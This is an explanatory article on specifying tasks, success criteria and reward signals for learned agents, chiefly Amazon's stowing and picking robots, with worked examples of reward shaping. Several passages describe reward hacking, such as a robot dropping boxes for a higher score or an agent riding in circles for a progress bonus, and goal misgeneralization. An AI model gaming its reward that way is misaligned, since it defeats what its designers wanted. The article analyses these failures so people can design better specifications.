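# Specifying Tasks and Success Criteria for Learned Agents in the Real World

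## What does it mean to specify a task for a learned agent?

Task specification means stating what an artificial agent should achieve, what it should avoid and which limits it should respect as it works. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that operates a computer. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples or through practice, so its makers describe the job rather than program each movement. The description may be a one-sentence instruction, a scoring formula or a checklist for a person who later reviews a video of the agent's work. Often there are several descriptions, which sometimes conflict with one another.

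A warehouse robot receives an item, such as a box of tea, and an order to put it in a storage bin. Robots already do this commercially. *Stow* (2025) describes Amazon's, which had made over 500,000 placements with a success rate above 85%. A human worker would treat the order as complete, but a robot with no other knowledge of warehouses could satisfy it by jamming the box in sideways on top of a glass jar.

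### Writing the test instead of the steps

A programmer who automates this job in the traditional way writes the steps, such as moving the gripper to certain coordinates, closing it until the pressure sensor reads a certain value, and lifting by 20 centimetres. The trainer of a learned agent writes a test and leaves the steps to an optimisation procedure, which gradually adjusts the agent's behaviour towards whatever scores well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes this as specifying an objective and then searching the space of possible programs for one that does well on it. He adds that, in practice, it must be possible to start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts, and score each one automatically. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* repeats his summary that older software automates what people can specify, while learned software automates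 what they can verify.

"Specify" in that slogan means specifying the steps. The trainer still has to specify the result, which is harder than it looks because written steps contain a lot of unstated knowledge. A programmer who codes a slow descent into the bin protects the tea without writing "do not damage the tea". When the agent finds the steps instead, the tea is protected only if the test or the training data favours steps that protect it.

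Many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by practising against a score. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* that these demonstrations include details nobody put into words, such as the order of actions and the final position of the arms. A newer approach requires no training for the particular task. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). With a planner, a record of its earlier actions and lessons drawn from them, it completed 23 of 36 trials on 12 real tasks, against 2 of 36 without these aids. With the record alone, it completed 19. In such a system, the written task and its context specify the goal, as a score does in reinforcement learning (training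 by trial and error), but somebody still has to decide which trials succeeded.

### The terms, on one item and one bin

The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes, such as camera images and joint positions, to what it does next. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It starts with the tea in a tray and ends when the robot lets go or runs out of time.

The standard account of how a policy improves with practice is the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018). Time runs in steps. At step *t* the agent receives a description of the state of its surroundings and picks an action; one step later it receives a number, the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers. Added up over an episode that ends at step *T*, they give the *return*:

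G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Sutton and Barto use nearly the same robot as an example, an arm that earns +1 for each object "successfully picked up and placed", with a small deduction for jerky movement. Their example leaves out the hard part, which is deciding when an object has been "successfully" picked up and placed.

A *success criterion* is the test used to decide this for a whole episode. For the tea, the test might require the box to end up entirely inside the correct bin, with no damage to the box or anything else. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold throughout the episode, whether or not the robot reaches the goal. For example, the robot must never press on other goods with more than a set force.

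It is useful to separate goals from constraints because vagueness in each does a different kind of harm. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on incompletely described tasks. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, completion fell 57.2 percentage points below the rate with full instructions, though most runs broke no rule and some agents paused to ask for the missing information. Vague constraints mainly reduced compliance. A missing constraint can therefore be harder to notice than a missing goal, because the agent may still finish the task.

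*Grounding* means connecting the words of a specification to things that sensors can measure. "The correct bin" has to become a region of a camera image, and "inside" a relation between two shapes. One system in the survey *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) turns an instruction and a view of the scene into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal, written in a formal planning language. Current robot policies handle grounding fairly well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, gave policies the same simulated tasks in different wordings. The best policy succeeded 38% of the time when the instructions spelled everything out. Its success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points when it had to look at the scene to resolve a reference ("the yellow fruit" for a banana), and by 11.1 points when the reference was left out entirely.

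Some things people care about have no sensor, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For example, a scale under the bin shows that something went in, but not what state it is in. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) extends the word to the entire reward function that a designer writes, and treats that function as evidence of what the designer wants. A *judge* uses the record of an episode to decide how well it went. The judge can be a person watching video, a program reading sensors, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

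### From purpose to behaviour

A task has four layers, from top to bottom: the purpose, the success criterion, the training signal and the trained robot's behaviour. The *purpose* is the reason someone wants the task done, for example so that a colleague can find the tea quickly next week or a customer receives it intact. The *specification* is everything people state, in any form, about what the agent should achieve, avoid and respect.

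Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind drew a similar distinction in 2018, between ideal, design and revealed specifications. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) restates it as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. The wishes are what the designers have in mind, the blueprint is the objective they use to build the system, and the behaviour reveals the objective that best describes what the system does. For physical work, it helps to treat the success criterion as a separate layer, because the test by which people accept a finished job often differs from the number used to train the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains an early form of this separation. Its small simulated worlds have two scores, a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function for what the designers care about.

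When people turn a purpose into a success criterion, they mostly leave out what seems too obvious to mention. "The tea is inside the correct bin" is true even if the box is wedged behind three others, where a colleague looking for it next week will not see it. People also leave more out as the job grows. Xu and Wu showed 50 participants demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked for the instruction they would give another person. The average instruction grew only from 9.1 words for tasks with a single manipulation to 15.8 words for tasks with three or more, while the share of actions, objects and destinations that people named outright fell from 0.89 to 0.27. Stating the purpose alone does not solve this problem. Instructions such as "I want the objects sorted by color" lowered the best policy's success rate by 15.2 points, because it then had to infer which physical result would count.

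Writing the criterion as code adds further errors. Huang and colleagues describe a task by its instruction, its range of starting layouts and its coded criteria. They use a separate symbol for success as the instruction intends it, which no program can compute directly. In all four robot benchmarks they examined, they found tasks whose code does not match the instruction, including 20 of the 42 tasks in the one benchmark they reviewed in full. In one benchmark, the code counts a bottle-shaking task as successful once the robot has lifted the bottle. In another, the instruction is to stack a bowl on the front bowl, but the code checks the back one.

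The researchers then rewrote one benchmark's criteria to fit its instructions and scored the same simulated episodes under both versions. The success rate of a coding agent that had read the original criteria while improving its skills fell from 51.6% to 45.0%, while that of an agent that had learned only from pass or fail results rose from 27.8% to 47.2%. The change in criteria alone turned a large lead into a tie. The rewritten criteria are the researchers' own reading of the instructions, so they too are an approximation.

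The training signal usually omits the parts of the criterion that are too hard to measure thousands of times. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a careful way to get from the criterion to the signal: listing the fundamental objectives, finding measurable outcomes for them, keeping an easily measured subset as reward terms, and fitting the weights to people's preferences. Even then, each step may leave something out. Suppose the warehouse gives the robot +1 when the scale under the bin registers the tea, and subtracts 0.01 for every second that passes. A careful placement in 20 seconds returns 0.80. Dropping the box from above takes 8 seconds and returns 0.92, even if the box is crushed, because a crushed box weighs as much as a whole one. Researchers call behaviour that scores well on the reward function but badly on what people wanted *reward hacking*. Better training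 makes it more likely because, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts it, a perfect optimiser is only as good as its metric.

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the training signal is right. Shah and colleagues report on an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct sequence. During training, its partner always followed the correct sequence, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong sequence, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. In a warehouse, if the correct bin happened to be the emptiest one in every training episode, then "use the emptiest bin" and "use the bin named in the order" would earn the same return, and training could produce either.

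Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They designed many of their examples to exhibit it, so the examples show that it can happen but give little idea of how often. Whether it counts as a fault of the specification depends on what "specification" includes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the reward function, the training environment and the training algorithm. By that definition, the trainer who never varied the bins also specified the task badly.

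### What a careful specification looks like

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example of the written form. It sets GPT-6 Astra 16 household tasks on a real two-armed robot and in a matched simulation. It specifies each task by its initial conditions, its goal and its process constraints, which cover the permitted actions and tools and whatever must stay true during execution. A trial succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal and keeps every constraint.

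| | Jelly handling | Bottle-cap unscrewing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | An unpackaged jelly rests freely on a green box; both grippers are empty | The bottle is fixed to the table with its cap on; both grippers are empty |
| Goal | Lift the jelly 5–20 cm, return it to the same box and release it | Unscrew the cap and lift it 3–5 cm clear of the opening |
| Process constraints | No crushing at any point; the left arm does the work | The bottle stays fixed; the right arm does the work |
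| Does not count | A lift and return that damages the jelly | Gripping the cap, turning the wrist, or loosening the thread partway |
| Successes | 0 of 3 real, 0 of 3 simulated | 0 of 3 real, 0 of 3 simulated |

The bottle-cap task shows why a specification should include the initial conditions, because the same instruction can describe different tasks. "Unscrew the cap" could mean giving a nearly unscrewed cap one short turn, but the cap in the test needs more rotation than the gripper can manage in one grasp, so the robot must let go, grip again and continue. Yu and colleagues also record whether the cap turns at all, as a sign of useful contact, but they use this only for diagnosis, not for scoring. Only the instruction reserves the cap for the right arm, since either arm can handle it in simulation.

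The success criterion for the jelly task forbids crushing the jelly, but the instruction given to the model does not mention this. The instruction for a related task with an orange segment does include the ban. The omission probably did not change the result, since in the failures that Yu and colleagues describe, the gripper closed on the jelly but the jelly stayed on the box. Still, a model that lifted the jelly and crushed it would have failed on a condition missing from its instruction.

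A program checks the simulated trials against fixed conditions, while a human observer judges the real ones from video. In a task where the robot must line up a charger's prongs with a socket, the observer passed all three real trials, while the program, which applies a fixed geometric tolerance, passed two of three simulated ones. A robot can get a perfect score on this task without plugging the charger in, because Yu and colleagues chose to test alignment separately from force.

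The benchmark lacks the training-signal layer because these criteria are used only to evaluate the model. It also lacks a purpose, since none of the task descriptions gives a reason for lifting a jelly and putting it back. This is harmless in a test of skill, but in a kitchen or a warehouse, the reason would settle questions that the description leaves to the observer's judgment, such as whether a small dent counts as crushing.

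## How is success defined for robots working in warehouses?

Some failed attempts are worse for a warehouse operator than others. If a robot cannot fit a jar of tea into a bin and takes it back, the operator loses a few seconds. If the robot drops the jar, someone has to retrieve it, and if the jar breaks, the operator loses a sale. A success criterion for this work therefore has to distinguish between kinds of failure, as well as between failure and success. Amazon's engineers have published a detailed example, with definitions, counts, times and a formula for choosing the robot's next move.

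### The stowing task and its targets

The shelves in *Stow* are tall fabric racks with dozens of bins. Amazon calls them pods, and small mobile robots carry them between the storage area and the workstations. Elastic bands across each bin stop goods from falling out. To stow an item, the robot must pull the bands aside, find or make room among the other goods, insert the item and let the bands close. Amazon's workers do this more than 14 billion times a year. A single warehouse can hold over a million different products, and new ones keep arriving, so the robot cannot rely on a stored description of each.

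A person first checks each item for damage, removes those the robot cannot handle (liquids, for example) and puts the rest on a conveyor. The items wait in a buffer with 32 slots. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it and software estimates how much space the robot could create in each bin. A planner then matches an item to a bin and a method. In a *direct insert*, the robot puts the item into free space. In a *bin sweep*, it first pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin aluminium plank. Engineers programmed these movements explicitly, while learned models interpret the images and, in a later version, predict which insertions will work.

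The targets are to stow 80% of the items in the warehouse at 300 units an hour, to pack as densely as people do, and to run for more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week. Amazon also has rules of "etiquette" that make items easier to find later. Every item should stay visible from the front, and books should go in with their titles facing out. The planner applies these rules when it chooses placements, but the published outcome counts don't list violations separately.

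### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Human annotators reviewed the 100,000 most recent attempts at a large warehouse. *Stow* defines four outcomes, but the results contain a fifth.

| Outcome | Definition | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The item is stowed correctly, with nothing dropped or damaged | 85,859 | 85.86% |
| Unproductive cycle | The item stays in the gripper and can return to the buffer; nothing is dropped or damaged | 9,311 | 9.31% |
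| "Amnesty" | The item, or one already in the pod, falls to the floor | 3,767 | 3.77% |
| Damage | The robot harms the item or one already in the pod | 244 | 0.24% |
| Other | Anything else that annotators thought someone should put right | 819 | 0.82% |

The last three rows are *defects*, outcomes that someone must put right. Together they make up 4.83% of attempts.

*Stow* calls the "other" class a "subjective catchall". It includes items that stick out of the bin and bands that do not close properly, either of which can cause trouble once the pod moves. This class has more than three times as many cases as the damage class, so much of what Amazon considers bad stowing depends on an annotator's judgment. Item tracking can label drops and unproductive cycles automatically, although people checked those labels too. *Stow* mentions no automatic label for damage.

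Each attempt has exactly one label, so a box that falls and breaks can appear in only one row, although the events overlap. Falls to the floor were the leading cause of damage, at over a quarter of it. Another 14% was damage to books during insertion, often because the pages caught on a neighbouring item and folded back. The gripper crushed lightweight boxes in a further 10% of cases. It squeezed every item with the same force, 80 newtons, and the engineers expect a gentler grip would still hold the light ones.

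Whether 0.24% is a low damage rate depends on how many items the robots stow. *Stow* calls the rate relatively low, but says that damage must stay very rare for the system to be commercially viable. At this rate, robots that handled 80% of Amazon's 14 billion yearly stows would damage about 27 million items a year.

### Speed, and the work it leaves out

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 units an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. That is 92% of the human rate and 75% of the target. People's speed varied more, as they were quick with small items but slower with large ones or when they had to crouch or climb a step ladder. *Stow* estimates that if robots filled only the top rows, the people stowing the rest would work 4.5% faster and would not need the ladders.

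Throughput, the number of units handled per hour, is easy to compare but doesn't count failed attempts, defects or damage. At the proportions in the table, a robot that stows 224 units an hour makes about 261 attempts. About 13 of those end in a defect, and the robot damages something about every hour and a half. *Stow* gives no defect rate for people, so readers can't tell from it whether 13 an hour is better or worse than manual stowing. Comparing the robot's throughput with a person's also leaves out the worker who checks and loads the items. One worker feeds three robots, which at this pace means loading an item roughly every five seconds.

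The success measures also omit injuries, although one of the robot's purposes is to make work on the overhead shelves safer. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that studies from 2021 and 2022 by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. Those studies predate the stowing robot, so they are not evidence against it, but they do show why an operator who wants fewer injuries should measure injuries. A robot can take over the ladder work while the pace rises elsewhere in the building.

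### The formula that chooses the next stow

At any moment the planner has up to 32 items and up to 52 bins to choose from. *Stow* scores each possible combination by the stowing rate it should lead to:

E[UPH(Y) | X, a] = Pr(Y=1 | X, a) · (Nₛ + 1) / (T + t(Y=1 | X, a)) + Pr(Y=0 | X, a) · Nₛ / (T + t(Y=0 | X, a))

- UPH is units per hour, and E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability.
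- X is the current state, including the contents of the bins and the buffer.
- a is the action under consideration, which consists of an item, a bin and a method of insertion.
- Y is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- Pr(Y | X, a) is the estimated probability of that outcome. *Stow* calls the model that supplies it the risk model.
- Nₛ is the number of successful stows so far in the period, and T is the time they have taken.
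- t(Y | X, a) is the predicted length of the next cycle if it ends in outcome Y.

The first term covers success, when the count rises by one and the clock advances by the length of a successful cycle. The second covers failure, when only the clock advances. The planner looks for the action with the highest total.

A simpler version gives almost the same ranking when one cycle is short compared with T. Let p be the probability of success, t̄ the expected length of the cycle, and r the current rate, Nₛ/T. The best action is then the one with the largest value of

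p − r · t̄

An attempt's score is therefore its chance of success minus the number of items the robot would stow in the same time at its current rate. At 224 units an hour, the robot stows one item every 16 seconds, so a 16-second attempt has one item subtracted from its score. When the pods are nearly full and the rate falls, less is subtracted for time, and riskier stows score better. *Stow* presents this as an advantage because the robot's tolerance for risk adapts to conditions.

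### Which failure scores better?

Y has only two values, so a drop, a crushed box and a harmless retry all count as Y = 0. The only thing that can distinguish them in the formula is how long they take. *Stow* reports the average times:

| Method | Success | Unproductive | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insert or stacking | 90.72%, 10.87 s | 5.68%, 18.24 s | 3.60%, 10.17 s |
| Bin sweep | 66.67%, 13.68 s | 23.66%, 19.69 s | 9.68%, 16.83 s |

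With both methods, a defect takes less time than an unproductive cycle, presumably because the robot does not have to return the item to the buffer. With direct inserts, a defect also takes less time than a success.

Suppose the robot has made 224 successful stows in exactly one hour, and its next direct insert fails. The running rate drops to 223.4 units an hour if the failure is a defect, and to 222.9 if the item goes safely back to the buffer. The formula alone therefore gives the defect a higher score than the safe return.

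The difference is large enough to change decisions. With the average times above, an action that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise returns the item ties with one that succeeds about 85% of the time and causes a defect whenever it fails. This means 15 defects per 100 attempts score the same as 10 harmless retries. Adding about eight seconds for each defect would remove the preference for defects over retries, and a person probably needs longer than that to retrieve an item from the floor. A broken item also costs money, which a time-based score doesn't measure directly.

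This interpretation comes from putting average times into the published formula. *Stow* does not report that the robot favours drops, and Amazon's working software may contain terms that the paper omits. The paper also does not specify which labels the risk model was trained on. If it was trained on the automatic labels, a crushed box that ended up in its bin may have counted as a success.

The same bias could affect people who prioritize fixes by how much time each failure takes. In the 100,000 attempts, unproductive cycles took up about 15% of the robot's cycle time and defects about 5%, so an engineer who cared only about the stowing rate would work on unproductive cycles first. *Stow* instead recommends putting disproportionate effort into reducing defects as the system grows, because unproductive cycles "only cost time", while drops and damage need a person to put them right.

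### What offsets the formula

Several parts of the system work against this preference. The planner scores only feasible actions, and the feasibility rules include safety and business constraints, such as keeping heavy items off high shelves. Geometric margins rule out insertions that are too tight. During a sweep, the controller limits the force on the goods in the bin. Afterwards, the robot compares the space it has made with the item's width and takes the item back if there is too little room. It also monitors the gripper during insertion so it can withdraw an item that hits the bin wall. These checks turn some potential defects into unproductive cycles, which is better for the warehouse even though it scores worse in the formula.

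A planner that favours actions likely to succeed usually avoids defects too, because in this system the methods that succeed more often also cause fewer defects. Direct inserts have a defect rate of 3.60%, compared with 9.68% for sweeps. The formula goes wrong mainly when two actions are about equally likely to succeed but fail in different ways.

This protection is incomplete because the robot senses a lack of space mainly through force, and soft or thin items transmit little force. In one example, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor without the robot detecting a problem. To gather training data, the learned version of the planner also relaxes the margins or picks a method at random in up to 5% of cases.

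The elastic bands are a real case in which speed outweighed the harm of a drop. In 4.8% of stows the robot failed to clear the bands completely, and a band could then catapult the item back out. The robot went ahead even when it detected the overlap, because 60% of such stows still succeeded and the attempt took only one to four more seconds. Under the formula, this is clearly right, since a 60% chance of a stow is worth nearly ten seconds at the robot's usual pace. But incomplete clearing caused 19% of all drops, or about 15 drops per 100 affected stows, compared with about 3 per 100 for the rest. *Stow* concludes that the behaviour has to change, and its engineers are developing a model for deciding when to abort.

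The 100,000 attempts used a simpler planner, so they do not show how well the learned risk model chooses. The simpler planner ranked methods by their past success rates and put the largest item that fitted into the smallest available space. Amazon compared the two planners in a separate test on one workstation, assigning each arriving pod to one of them at random. The average rate was 307.6 units an hour with the simpler planner and 326 with the learned model, a statistically significant gain of about 6% (the text of *Stow* gives 7%). The published result does not include defect counts, so it cannot show whether the extra speed came with more drops.

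### Robin and the single label

Success was defined more simply for Robin, an earlier Amazon robot that lifts packages from a pile on a conveyor belt with eight suction cups and sets them one at a time on mobile robots. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) name three ways Robin can fail. In a *planning failure*, it finds no pick it can reach without a collision. In a *holding failure*, it lifts a package and loses it. In a *multi-pick failure*, it carries away more than one package at once.

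Robin's success predictor estimates the probability that a possible pick will work. Each pick is defined by a contact point, an angle and a set of active suction cups. The most useful features include the height of the package, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how squarely they meet the surface. Li and colleagues trained the predictor on about 395,000 past picks, of which 59,646 had failed. They included a higher share of failures than occurs in normal work because a model that always predicted success would be right over 94% of the time in their evaluation data but useless for choosing between picks.

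Amazon then compared ranking methods on its working robots, with about 1.16 million picks for each. The best hand-written rule succeeded 92.28% of the time. Ranking by the learned predictor alone raised this to 93.73%, cutting failures by nearly a fifth. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in a follow-up, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, that Robin had handled over 2 billion packages.

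Robin's failure rate is the share of picks in which a package does not get from the belt to the mobile robot. Taken literally, this mainly captures holding failures. It excludes planning failures, which involve no pick, and it can miss multi-picks, because the intended package may well arrive along with one that should have gone elsewhere. The rate also varies with conditions. Li and colleagues report 98% success over 200 million packages in production but 96.20% for the same ranking method in a smaller test, which let the robot choose contact points up to 30 cm from the centre of a package.

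A single label is easier to justify for Robin than for the stowing robot, because Robin's goods are already packed and a lost package can often stay on the belt for another try. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to unpackaged items at Amazon, including glasses and books, which a bad pick can damage more easily. Their predictor also learns from picks marked only as successes or failures. Because successes outnumber failures by about 11 to 1, they weight the two classes differently in training. These weights correct for how rare failures are, not for how serious each failure is.

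### Which attempts count?

A success rate also depends on its denominator. Amazon uses the name Vulcan for both the stowing robot and a companion robot that picks ordered items out of the pods. Park, Kulick and colleagues report in *Vulcan Pick* that the picking robot succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts between January and March 2025, or 90.9%. The warehouse had assigned it 6,561 requests in that period, and Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) points out that it completed about 71.5% of them.

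Most of the gap comes from requests that the robot declined. In 19% of cases it opened the bands, looked into the bin and found no plan with an acceptable risk, often because the item was behind another or had no surface that the suction cup could reach. Declining protects the goods, but a mobile robot must then take the whole pod to a human worker, which adds traffic to the floor.

Amazon had also screened the requests before assigning them, using software that examines photographs of each bin and sends unsuitable items directly to people. Planning failures fell from more than 60% of requests to less than 20% after Park and colleagues introduced this screening. The robot's results improved partly because its job became easier, so the 90.9% figure measures the robot and the screening software together.

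An "attempt" can include several tries. If the suction cup loses its grip, a camera tracks where the item has moved and the robot tries again, up to three times. Without these corrections, the same 5,157 attempts would have produced 4,447 successes, or 86%.

Park and colleagues separate failures by type, as *Stow* does. The robot missed the item 308 times, and a missed item usually stays in the bin. It pulled out more than one item 121 times, dropped an item outside the conveyor 20 times, took the wrong item 16 times and caused damage 7 times. The last four types add up to about 3% of attempts, which is closer to the share the warehouse has to put right than the 9.1% overall failure rate.

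The success rate also depends on the size of the job being counted. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a supermarket robot on 70 restocking tasks of about ten items each. The robot succeeded on over 98% of items but only a little over 87% of tasks. Eight of the nine failed tasks were partial failures, mostly small errors in placement, and one needed a person to step in. A shop that needs a full shelf by opening time would care more about the task rate, while one that can tidy up later might accept the item rate.

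Companies often advertise a robot's coverage, the share of products it can handle. Amazon puts Vulcan's coverage at about 75%. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* quotes the company as saying that Blue Jay, a robot with several arms announced in October 2025, could already pick, stow and consolidate about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*. BGR attributes the decision to high costs, difficulties in fitting the robot into warehouse work and changed priorities. Coverage measures none of these factors, nor how often the robot succeeds with the products it can handle.

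Huxiu reports that in October 2026 Amazon had over a million robots but only a few thousand arms that pick up goods or packages, although it expected to more than double the number of arms during the year. According to Infobae, Vulcan works in Spokane in the United States and Hamburg in Germany, and Amazon plans to use it more widely in 2027.

### General robot models and the intervention count

Newer systems replace much of the hand-written control with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Nomagic, a Polish-American maker of warehouse robots, has deployed one for the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. It measures the result by counting *interventions*, the times a person must help, correct or restart the robot. *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's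 claim that the model has roughly halved the interventions its robots require.

Interventions matter commercially because they determine how many robots one person can look after. Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, told Kahn that automation often stops being profitable if a robot needs help even once an hour. Amazon's stowing robot makes about 261 attempts an hour, so if it needed help once an hour, 99.6% of its attempts would need none. At 99.9%, the reliability that Nomagic considers necessary, it would need help about once every four hours. *Stow* lists running without human intervention among its requirements but reports no intervention rate.

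Nomagic's claim does not include a starting rate. Interventions would halve if they fell from ten an hour to five or from two a day to one, but only the second change would allow a night shift without staff. The phrase "caused by its robots" also excludes stoppages with other causes, so someone has to decide what caused each one. An intervention count can miss defects, because a robot can crush a box and keep working without triggering an intervention.

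Nomagic acknowledges that its VLA model does not reach the 99.9% figure on its own. The company surrounds the model with what it calls a harness, which includes older control software that catches errors and enforces safety limits. The harness also includes remote operations, so the reliability of the whole service may depend partly on people working off-site. That reliability is the relevant number for a customer, but it is a weaker measure of how often the model makes the right movement. Nomagic reports two million picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone, and at that volume 99.9% success per pick would still leave 2,000 failures a month.

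These models can learn to work faster from their training data. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, describes a model trained on demonstrations of repetitive work in which the developers sped up the movements through free space. This should raise throughput without rushing contact, when damage is more likely.

A test procedure can hide some of the consequences of failure. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a trial in which a VLA-controlled robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, moving each into a package box. Each bag was one episode with a one-minute limit. Common failures included grasping several bags at once, dropping a bag outside the box and leaving one partly sticking out. After every episode, successful or not, the researchers removed the bag the robot had tried to move. This gave each bag a fair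 and separate test, but the results leave out any trouble a misplaced bag would cause for the next one and the time a worker would spend removing it.

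## How is a success criterion turned into a signal that an agent can learn from?

The simplest training signal copies the success criterion by giving the robot a reward of 1 at the end of an episode that meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a *sparse reward* because the reward is 0 at nearly every step. A sparse reward adds no errors beyond those already in the criterion, but a robot with no prior training learns from it very slowly.

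Suppose a robot that moves at random gets the tea into the bin once in 10,000 attempts. At 16 seconds per attempt, it would run for about 44 hours before its first reward, and until then everything it tried would score the same. Even the first success doesn't show which of several hundred movements mattered. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of an espresso-making robot that grips the coffee holder at the wrong angle and fails later, when it tries to lock the holder into the machine. The robot gets a zero at the end of the attempt, even though the mistake was the earlier grip. Working out which actions caused a result is the *credit assignment* problem.

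*Rewarding DINO* (2026) compared reward types on simulated tasks and counted a task as solved once the policy completed it ten times in a row. The policy solved most of the tasks only when it also received feedback during the attempt. A reward given only for success works much better if the robot already succeeds occasionally. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, describes SimpleVLA-RL, whose only reward is a simulator's success check. It started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task and reached near-perfect performance in simulation, where many attempts are easy to run and the program has the exact position of every object.

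### Dense rewards and their weights

A *dense reward* gives feedback at most steps. It is usually a weighted sum, for example:

R = w₁ · progress − w₂ · time − w₃ · force − w₄ · damage

The weights determine how much of one criterion offsets a given amount of another. In the earlier tea example, dropping the box scored 0.12 more than placing it carefully. If every drop crushed the box, a damage penalty of more than 0.12 would make careful placement score higher. If only one drop in five crushed it, the penalty would have to exceed 0.60, because the average loss per drop is a fifth of the penalty. With a time penalty of 0.01 per second, 0.60 is equivalent to one minute of the robot's time.

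A designer who raises the penalty until the dropping stops has therefore tuned it to the current boxes. With sturdier boxes that break one time in ten, the robot would start dropping them again. That may be the right decision if a broken box really delays the work by only a minute, so it is safer to base the penalty on how serious the damage is than on how the robot behaves. The penalty also works only if something can detect the damage.

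### A progress bonus that cannot be collected twice

Progress bonuses can reward a robot repeatedly for the same progress. Suppose the item is 30 cm from the bin, the robot moves it 10 cm per step, and the episode lasts at most 100 steps. Placing the item earns 10 points. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 point for every step towards the bin. Moving the item straight to the bin earns 13 points, but moving it forward and back 50 times earns 50.

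*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. Each move from s to the next state s′ then earns an additional

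F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ = 1 and the bonus is just the change in potential. Over an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In the example, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the bin, which is −3 at the start and 0 in the bin. Each step closer now earns 1, and each step away loses 1.

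| Behaviour | Placement reward alone | With the naive bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the bin | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 3 |

The potential-based bonus adds 3 to both rows, so the direct route keeps its original lead of 10 points. The back-and-forth robot gets 3 instead of 0 because the potential of the last state is set to zero, even if the episode ends only because time ran out. Without this rule, a robot could leave the item leaning against the edge of the bin and keep most of its progress bonus. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) proposes the rule after writing the shaped return as the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The robot can't influence Φ(s₀), but it can influence Φ(s_N) through where the episode ends. In the paper's example, an ending with reward 0 and potential 1,000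 beats an ending with reward 100 and potential 10 whenever γ is above 10/99.

The general proof is that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best even if the potential is a poor guide. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this also holds if the potential changes during training. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make the robot prefer a worse policy in some environments.

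*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns against leaving γ out of the formula when later rewards are discounted. Without γ, a robot that is 80% of the way to its goal could keep its bonus by standing still, but might lose it by attempting the last, risky movement. With γ = 0.99 in the formula, a robot standing still at a potential of 0.8 loses 0.008 per step, which eventually cancels the whole bonus.

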